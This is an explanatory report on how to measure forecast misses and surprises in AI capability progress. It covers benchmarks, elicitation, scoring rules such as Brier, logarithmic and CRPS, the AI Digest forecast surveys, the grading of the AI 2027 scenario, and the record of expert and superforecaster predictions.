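# Measuring forecasting misses and surprises in AI capability progress

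## What counts as a surprise

AI forecasting means recording predictions of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and by when. Developers and governments need these forecasts to decide how much to test a new system and which dangers to prepare for first. Many observers think the forecasts have lagged behind events. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in the *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on more than 100 experts, that capabilities are improving "faster than many experts anticipated". Grey and Segerie (2025) go further in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, writing that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade".

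The stronger claim rests on different kinds of evidence. Grey and Segerie cite a 2021 contest, run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, which they had considered very unlikely. This was a forecast miss, meaning an outcome outside the range that a dated, written forecast gave for it. Grey and Segerie also cite the rise from 5% to 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, when OpenAI introduced its o3 model. For this they cite only a general expectation that progress would take years, so the jump doesn't show that a forecast missed. Other surprises involve capabilities that already existed but that nobody had tested for, or come from a change in the test.

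### Benchmarks and what they measure

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are standardised tests with a fixed set of tasks and a score. Each benchmark can distinguish between models only within a certain range of ability. Once the best models score close to 100%, the benchmark is saturated and no longer shows which is better. The same problem occurs near 0%, so scores on a very hard benchmark can stay flat for years while models improve.

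A score also depends on how the tester runs the model. Testers usually run a model in a harness, often called a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Elicitation is the wider effort to get the best performance out of a model, and includes the harness, the prompts, any extra training and the computing budget. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, describes its process on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff try a new model on a small development set, choose a harness and fix spurious failures before starting the main test, which has six runs per task under a limit on time and text.

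Two measures that combine many results recur in this field. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and gives each model one number, so that models can be compared even after single benchmarks saturate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the relation it fits:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

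A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Each benchmark also has a slope, which determines how sharply the expected score rises with capability, so the same gain can look moderate on one benchmark and startling on another. Epoch AI fixes the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In its worked example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but different slopes, and a rise in ECI from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

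To calculate its time horizon measure, METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that curve crosses 50%. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on its own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Estimates for single models are much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A forecast has therefore clearly missed only when the outcome's confidence interval does not overlap the forecast's range.

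### Four dates

For any capability, we can ask when a model first had it, when someone first elicited it, when a test first recorded it, and when forecasters expected it to appear. People who call something a surprise are comparing two of these dates, usually without saying which.

Nobody directly observes when a model gains a capability. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions", so a model has a capability only under some harness and budget. Success at a task proves that the model had the capability by then, but it is much harder to show from failures that a model lacks one, because, as the same report notes, performance depends heavily on the prompt and the examples. In the report's example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, where one might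 have expected slow improvement as models grew.

Results are recorded even later, since METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. It also skips some models and warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable ones. A company may also have scores that nobody outside it has seen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a future in which AI advances quickly inside laboratories and outsiders learn little until the developers decide to deploy it.

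The expected date is really a range, and it has a date of its own, the day on which the forecaster wrote it down.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. In January 2023, a panel of forecasters predicts when an AI model will first be able to find and repair a hidden fault in a large accounting program. The panel gives an 80% chance that this will first happen between January 2025 and December 2028, a range called its 80% prediction interval.

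| Date | What happens | Against the panel's interval |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | A company releases a model that could do the task in the right harness. Nobody tries. | Ten months too early: a miss |
| October 2024 | An engineer gives the model a search tool and twenty attempts, and it succeeds. | Three months too early: a miss |
| June 2025 | The first benchmark for such tasks appears, and the newest model scores 60%. | Inside: no miss |

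Someone reading the news in June 2025 sees a score of 60% where there was none before and takes it for a leap. The panel can fairly reply that its forecast held. The engineer has known about the capability for eight months. If a researcher then retrospectively runs the new benchmark on the March 2024 model in the engineer's harness and gets 45%, the leap becomes a gain of 15 percentage points in 15 months. All of these people have their facts right. The panel could have prevented the disagreement by specifying which event it meant, such as the first public demonstration.

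### Was it measured, and could anyone have foreseen it?

We sort cases by whether anyone was measuring the capability while it grew and whether a forecaster could have foreseen the gain from the data available at the time.

Measurement here requires a series of results on the same test under comparable conditions. Such series are rarer than one would expect from the number of benchmarks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones and became an audit of why that attempt failed. Capability records could rarely be linked to records of computing resources, new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the old scale, testing protocols changed, and many observations traced back to a handful of sources.

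A gain that was both measured and foreseeable is ordinary progress. Forecasters can still miss it by ignoring the trend or expecting it to change, but that is a forecasting error.

A measured gain is an unforeseen jump if it falls outside the range that a reasonable forecast from earlier data would have given. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a possible example. It estimates the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model must answer without first writing out its reasoning, and puts it between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. Using data through April 2026, the same researchers had made a median prediction that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and had estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade. Even the low end of the new estimate is above the 2028 figure. It is still uncertain whether the forecast missed, because the model nearly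 saturates the tasks, which makes the estimate imprecise, and because a miss depends on the forecast's range as well as its median.

An unmeasured gain is one that was predictable or already present but that no test or forecast had recorded. Sometimes only outsiders lack the record. Anthropic shared benchmark scores of unreleased models with METR for a study published in November 2026, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a co-founder's explanation that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens within the companies. The blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a pattern of steady progress with a single jump, but that this pattern no longer fits once the internal models are added to the chart.

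The remaining case, an ability that was neither measured nor foreseeable, is the hardest to establish. Ganguli and colleagues described in their 2022 paper *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* how specific abilities can appear abruptly while overall performance rises smoothly. If nobody was tracking such an ability, it is difficult to tell whether it was unpredictable or simply went unexamined. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. A retrospective evaluation can supply the missing earlier measurements, and some of these abilities then turn out to have been foreseeable.

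### Surprising to whom

A gain in AI capability was foreseen if someone wrote it down beforehand. It was foreseeable if a baseline forecast, a simple rule fixed in advance such as an extrapolated trend, would have covered it. A gain can be one without the other. Someone may guess correctly without supporting data, or a whole field may fail to write down a gain that an extrapolated trend would have covered.

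The baseline depends on which data go into it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, extrapolated one trend from models released in 2023 or later and another from sparser data going back to 2019. Both trends would have underestimated the most recent year of progress, but the longer one would have missed by more, so that year is a bigger surprise to a forecaster who relies on the longer record.

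Whether a result is surprising also depends on the forecaster. Grey and Segerie recount that forecasters in the 2023 round of Steinhardt's contest again guessed too low. But the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, which means he had thought a higher score more likely than not. The result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell at his 66th percentile, so neither result was remarkable for him. A claim that a result was surprising can therefore be checked only if it specifies the forecaster and the information considered.

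Impressions are a poor substitute for dated forecasts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units on its scale and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at close to 1, which doesn't match how people felt about the two. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl suggest one reason impressions change: capabilities that would have seemed startling a year earlier soon get only a brief mention in product updates. People may also claim afterwards that they weren't surprised. When METR's Anthropic study found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, thezvi reported not being surprised and recalled that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. A range like Greenblatt's can be scored against the result, but a later claim to have expected the result is weak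 evidence without a dated forecast to support it.

Progress that falls short of a forecast is as much a surprise as progress that exceeds it. In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that on real research work inside those companies AI completes far shorter tasks than extrapolations of METR's trend imply, and far shorter than in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid progress. But thezvi, writing the same month, judged the speedup at Anthropic to be several months *ahead* of the *AI 2027* timeline. Both can be right, because a scenario can include too little progress on one measure and too much on another. Naam's evidence counts against projecting METR's curve onto office work, but much less against the curve itself, which METR measures on self-contained tasks that a computer can grade. METR had already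 cautioned that a time horizon of a given number of hours does not mean people can hand over all work of that length to AI.

### The order of checks

Surprises are worth sorting because they call for different remedies. If a jump was truly unforeseeable, more tests of the old kind would have given no warning, so it is sensible for developers and regulators to leave a safety margin by planning for the next model to exceed its forecast. An unmeasured gain calls for more testing, done earlier and with better elicitation. Mistaking an unmeasured gain for an unforeseeable one leads to caution that an inexpensive test could have replaced, and the opposite mistake leads people to trust tests that cannot warn them.

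An investigator can work through seven checks to find out which it was. The order matters because an undetected flaw in the data will look like a surprise in every later check.

1. Score the forecast. Find what someone wrote down and when, and see whether the outcome fell outside the stated range, above or below.
2. Test the trend. Ask whether the result is too far from the earlier series to be noise. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours, was double that of the previous leader two months before, but with an interval from 5 to 66 hours the acceleration could be an artefact.
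3. Check the test. Scoring rules and task sets can move a number by themselves. When METR (2026) changed its task suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models were the same.
4. Check elicitation. See whether the older models had the same harness, prompts and computing budget as the new one.
5. Check when measurement began, and run the test on earlier models if they are still available.
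6. Run a backtest: fit a forecasting method only on data from before a cutoff date and score it on what came after. This is the most direct test of whether the gain was foreseeable.
7. Count the surprises, and count the forecasts that held alongside them.

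## Scoring a forecast against what happened

Scoring rules turn the gap between a forecast and the outcome into a number, so people can compare forecasters and add up their errors. Checking only whether the outcome fell outside the forecast's range treats a result one point outside the range the same as one thirty points outside, and it doesn't work for a forecaster who gave a single number. The right rule depends on the form of the forecast.

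### Scoring rules

For yes-or-no questions the usual choice is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident wrong one scores 1, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Squaring the difference encourages honesty, because someone who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by saying 70%. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and o, they would do better to say 100%.

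The logarithmic score measures surprise directly:

surprise = −log₂(p)

In this formula, p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and surprise is measured in bits. An outcome rated at 50% carries one bit of surprise, one rated at 25% carries two, and each further halving adds another. The two rules differ most on unlikely events. If something happens that one forecaster rated at 4% and another at 0.1%, their Brier scores are close, at 0.92 and 0.998, but their surprises are 4.6 and 10 bits. This makes the logarithmic score better suited to studying surprises, but one overconfident answer can dominate an average. A forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of zero gets an infinite score.

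Benchmark scores and revenues are quantities, and a forecaster may spread probability over a whole range of values. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) handles this case:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or lower, y is the actual outcome, and the term in square brackets is 0 when x is below y and 1 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores at every possible threshold. The result is in the same units as the quantity being forecast, and for a single-number forecast it is the distance between that number and the outcome.

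Suppose three people forecast a benchmark score, all centred on 62%, and the outcome is 82%. The first gives only the figure 62% and scores 20 points. The second gives a bell curve with an 80% interval from 52% to 72% and scores about 16. The third gives a wider bell curve, with an 80% interval from 37% to 87%, and scores about 12, the best of the three. If the outcome had been 62%, the order would have reversed, with scores of 0, 2 and 5.

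The simplest test is interval coverage, which requires only the forecast ranges and measures the share of them that contain the outcome. Good 80% intervals should contain it about 80% of the time. A lower share suggests overconfidence, and a higher one suggests excessive caution. However, a forecaster can easily game the test, reaching 80% by answering "between 0% and 100%" four times out of five and giving a clearly wrong range the fifth time.

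### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, surveyed people on what they expected from AI in 2025. The survey, described in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Every question was optional, and 421 respondents remained after filtering. AI Digest found them through X, its mailing list and its staff's own networks, so they were not a representative sample of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years of it or less. Half expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. If this group underestimated something,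 most other people probably did too.

Five questions were about benchmarks related to AI research and development. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code earns 0 and an engineer's reference solution earns 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from real Python projects, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld tests simple computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems. Two more questions were about the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem.

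| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome, end of 2025 | 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Annualised revenue | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% of 111 |
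| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

The forecasters did well on the benchmarks. Across the five benchmark rows, about 81% of their 80% intervals contained the outcome. Including revenue and public concern lowers the share to about 77%. But those 906 intervals cover only seven outcomes, and benchmark results tend to rise and fall together, so this is much weaker evidence of good calibration than 906 independent results would be. The OSWorld figure may also be out of date, because Epoch AI raised that outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

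The near-perfect FrontierMath median was partly luck, because two opposite errors nearly cancelled when the responses were pooled. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and reported a FrontierMath score of about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. The median forecast from respondents who answered before the announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and o3's score had passed it before 2025 began. The median from those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high.

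The RE-Bench result is also uncertain because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks other late-2025 models might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low.

Cybench is the benchmark that respondents most clearly got wrong. Epoch AI infers two causes from the few dozen written explanations. Some respondents judged the tasks to be hard and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores that might attract scrutiny, which is a forecast about disclosure more than about capability. The median forecast was off by 20 points, but 70% of the intervals contained the outcome, so by the definition of a forecast miss used so far, Cybench was a miss for three in ten of the people who gave a range.

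Respondents underestimated revenue the most, partly because the questionnaire gave them a starting figure that was too low. It listed annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) as $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at around $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the corrected figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who came third in the survey, had forecast about $17 billion. She concluded on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the low starting figure accounted for much of her error.

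By contrast, public concern rose by only about half, although the median respondent had expected it to more than quadruple. Epoch AI suspects that many people just picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

### Risk levels, and a disputed resolution

The remaining questions were whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gave its models under the framework it published in 2023. These are yes-or-no questions, so the Brier and logarithmic scores apply. The scores below are for the median probability.

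| Rating change by end of 2025 | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.74 bits |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 | 0.62 bits |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 | 1.74 bits |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | No result | – | – |

Across the three resolved questions, the median forecaster had an average Brier score of 0.26 and an average surprise of 1.03 bits. This is slightly worse than answering 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25 and exactly 1 bit.

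That verdict depends on the weapons question. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve the weapons and persuasion questions as ambiguous, because the new framework tracked weapons differently and didn't track persuasion at all. The final resolution counted the weapons question as a yes, and Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old threshold for helping non-experts. Without that question, the averages improve to 0.14 and 0.68 bits, clearly better than a coin flip. With so few questions, a decision about the wording of one can affect the averages more than the forecasters' knowledge does.

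The person who chooses the scoring method and the resolutions should not be competing. Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, made both choices and stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason, as he explains in the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as the rest. On the leaderboard's scale, where higher is better, they averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the rest averaged +0.059, a difference well within chance. That weakens the inference, which Lifland himself calls naive, that a group that forecast benchmarks well is also on track with its median date of 2030 for human-level AI.

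### Scale and starting value

A 20-point error on Cybench sounds almost three times as bad as a 7-point error on SWE-bench Verified. Percentage points are a poor unit for this comparison, because a model going from 50% to 55% has usually improved less than one going from 90% to 95%. A common remedy is to convert scores to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(s / (1 − s))

where s is the score as a fraction. There is a good reason to choose this scale. In the formula behind the ECI, the log-odds of a benchmark score rise in a straight line with a model's capability. The benchmark's slope cancels when dividing one gain by another on the same benchmark. If that formula holds, the ratio of the actual to the forecast gain in log-odds shows how much capability rose compared with what the forecast implied.

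For Cybench, the starting score of 35% has log-odds of −0.62, the forecast of 62% has 0.49, and the outcome of 82% has 1.52. The actual gain in log-odds was 2.14, or 1.9 times the forecast gain of 1.11. In percentage points, the actual gain was 47, or 1.7 times the forecast gain of 27.

The choice of starting value matters even more. The survey listed 35% as the best Cybench score, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. For SWE-bench Verified, the survey first listed 55%, and the best score allowed under its rules reached 62% in December 2024. Epoch AI's table also lists 71.7%, which OpenAI reported for o3, but that was the best of five attempts per problem and the survey's rules allowed only single attempts.

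| Benchmark and starting score | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain, percentage points | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench from 35% | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Cybench from 45% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified from 55% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified from 62% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified from 71.7% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Using the same forecasts and outcomes, a critic of the SWE-bench forecast can say that models made half the predicted progress, and a defender can say 70%, depending on the starting score they choose. The error has the same direction either way, so the direction is safer to report than the ratio.

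Measuring the error from the forecast to the outcome avoids the problem of the starting score, but the problem of scale remains. The OSWorld score was 12.6 points above its median forecast, and the SWE-bench Verified score was 7.1 points below. In log-odds the two errors are nearly the same size, 0.57 and 0.55, because the SWE-bench scores are closer to the ceiling. The log-odds comparison assumes that the ceiling is 100%, but faulty test items can lower it.

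### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise for 2026, with forecasts due by 25 January. The questions still cover benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, with a new one on uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to people's work. As before, the headline forecast for each question is the median of the respondents' medians. This indicates what a typical respondent expected but gives no range for the group, so judging whether an outcome was a miss requires the individual intervals.

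Scores given before the year ends are provisional, except on questions that have already resolved. A question about crossing a threshold can resolve early, and by May 2025 two risk questions from the first survey had resolved as yes. A question about the best score by December stays open until December. In May, the top OSWorld score had covered about half the distance to its median forecast, which might have suggested that the forecast was on course, but the final score was well above it.

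Cotra's forecasts for 2026 include a 60% interval, from the 20th to the 80th percentile. For the three companies' combined annualised revenue in December, her median is $110 billion and her interval is $60 billion to $300 billion. For the longest 50% time horizon that METR reports, her median is 24 hours and her 20th percentile is 15 hours. At her 80th percentile, the horizon is too long for METR to bound accurately, perhaps 40 hours in reality, so nobody could measure her error precisely in that case.

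### Grading a scenario by its pace

*AI 2027* needs a different kind of score, because it sets out one detailed course of events from April 2025 onwards. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, grades it by asking how fast the world is moving along that course. A pace of 1 means that progress matches the scenario, and a pace of 0.5 means that it is half as fast. The group's rule for projecting a date, which AI Futures Project gives in a footnote, is:

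expected date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace

With a start of 2025.25 and a pace of 0.75, an event that the scenario places at the beginning of 2027 moves to about August 2027. Rearranging the rule gives the pace for a single quantity, which is the time it took to reach today's level in the scenario divided by the time it took in reality. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion at publication and $500 billion by October 2025, about six months later. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion in June, after two or three months, so the pace for valuation was between a third and a half.

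In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put overall progress at roughly 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. That average combined very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The top score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, achieving about a fifth of the predicted gain.

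The grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group got 65% by averaging within categories and then across them, and variants of this method gave 58% to 66%. Treating all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less informative than direct measures of capability. That is a reasonable argument, but the grade can change by as much as 26 percentage points depending on how the predictions are weighted and averaged.

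For coding time horizons, the result depends on which forecast is used. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown in a graph the group had published, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario, it was growing at 1.04 times the expected pace, so progress that looked slow on the graph was close to what the model implied.

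A pace ratio also depends on an agreed starting point. The scenario estimated how much AI was speeding up AI software research in early 2025, but the forecasters later decided that this estimate had been too high. Their figure for the end of 2025 was therefore close to their original figure for the start, and the pace came out very low. Most of that shortfall came from correcting the early-2025 estimate, so it is weak evidence about the speed of progress since.

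In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put real progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on the metrics and how they are averaged, up from 65% in February. Part of the increase may come from a change in which predictions were counted. The group had removed its old ones, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, among which SWE-bench Verified had been especially slow. Adding the internal OpenAI data that Naam uses would lower the August figure.

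The ratio doesn't include probabilities, so it can't show whether the authors were wrong about what they believed. In the central trajectory used for the grading, a superhuman coder, an AI that surpasses the best human programmers, arrives in March 2027. Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for that milestone, which at a constant pace corresponds to about 40% of the scenario's speed. By the February grade, AI progress was slower than in the scenario but faster than Lifland had expected.

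The assessment changed again in November because of one measure, the speedup that METR had found at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives it as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. They wrote that if METR is right, this acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Measured from April 2025, a five-month lead means a pace about 1.3 times that in *AI 2027*. This figure covers only the acceleration caused by AI, so it doesn't replace August's 70% to 90%, which averaged many measures.

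This time the forecasters also had a probability to score. Their most aggressive model, less than three months old, had given under 4% to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026. That gives a logarithmic score of at least 4.6 bits, which makes the outcome more surprising than four heads in a row. But the threshold of 1.7 was taken from the result. A question written in August might have asked about 1.5, and the model must have given that at least as high a probability. The outcome is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published report. Outsiders can't yet check the outcome used to calculate the score.

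## What the record of expert forecasts shows, in both directions

Some forecasts about AI are now old enough to score against public outcomes, so they can be used to test Grey and Segerie's claim that AI has consistently surprised experts. Between 2021 and 2025, forecasters repeatedly underestimated language models. But they also overestimated progress on some other questions, and software developers expected AI to save them time when it slowed them down.

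### Language benchmarks

Steinhardt's 2021 contest covered four benchmarks, including MATH, the best known. He ran it on Hypermind, which pays forecasters for accuracy, and 60 to 70 people took part. They gave probability distributions for the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June in each of the next four years.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
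| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. The two vision results were within them, one slightly above the central forecast and one slightly below.

The size of the MATH miss was partly luck. The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva model, and Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* notes that the Minerva paper appeared one day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%, so if Google had published two days later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic. But the forecasters' prediction for June 2023 would still have been far too low, at 21% against a result of 69.6%.

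Forecasters with better pay and tools also underestimated progress on MATH. The prizes on Hypermind came to roughly $20 per person per question, and its interface limited how wide some distributions could be. Steinhardt therefore also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to forecast the 2026 MATH score in a tool without that limit. The score that models reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

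There is less evidence about AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes from the contest that both AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, systematically underestimated progress. But in the first year, the evidence about experts consisted mostly of Steinhardt's own surprise and informal conversations. By the second year, experts had registered forecasts. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked himself and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, joint first, followed by the experts, the superforecasters and then Hypermind. He thought the experts had improved partly because they were making formal predictions with some money at stake.

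Hypermind's second MMLU forecast was a particularly avoidable error. While the question was open, the median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, and Steinhardt pointed out that combining the methods of two existing models would already give 74.2%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%.

Steinhardt had also written down his reasoning, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had found it easy to imagine a gain of 14 percentage points on MATH, and the actual gain was about 18. He had expected better prompting and larger models to help, and they probably did. But he had forgotten that new models would also learn from more data, and that the next model to set the record might have less mathematical training than the previous one.

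The Forecasting Research Institute asked about some of the same benchmarks in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered up to 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. Four of them concerned AI tests, including QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level AI systems reached in July 2025. This report calculates the surprise in bits from the institute's probabilities.

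| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Surprise | Domain experts' probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 3.4 bits | 21.4% | 2.2 bits |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 3.8 bits | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 2.3 bits | 43.5% | 1.2 bits |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated all four, and the superforecasters did so by more. The experts may have done better partly because they knew about recent results. In the tournament's opening stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt suspects that the experts had heard about Minerva before they forecast. One participant commented on Steinhardt's post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

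Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favors such rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

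The tournament's participants underestimated language models but overestimated green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Participants also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

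### Tasks and milestones

Benchmark scores are easy to check, but they leave out much of what people want to know, such as when AI will write a good essay or drive a truck. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked machine-learning researchers such questions since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, whose median forecasts included 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing a high-school essay and 2027 for driving a truck. The paper notes that researchers expected many milestones within ten years, which would let later readers test how reliable the experts were.

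Planned Obsolescence judged in 2023 that the first survey had been reasonably well calibrated, although progress had come earlier than forecast in language and programming and later in games and robotics. The researchers surveyed had expected AI to write simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list, in about 2026, but it did so in 2021.

The second survey, in mid-2022, was less accurate, although the researchers had six more years of evidence. Minerva had already beaten the MATH forecasts, a recent sign that language models were improving quickly. The researchers still expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did so within months.

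The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel of more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters, who answer new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, in which the median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The answers vary widely around that median, with about half of the variation coming from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

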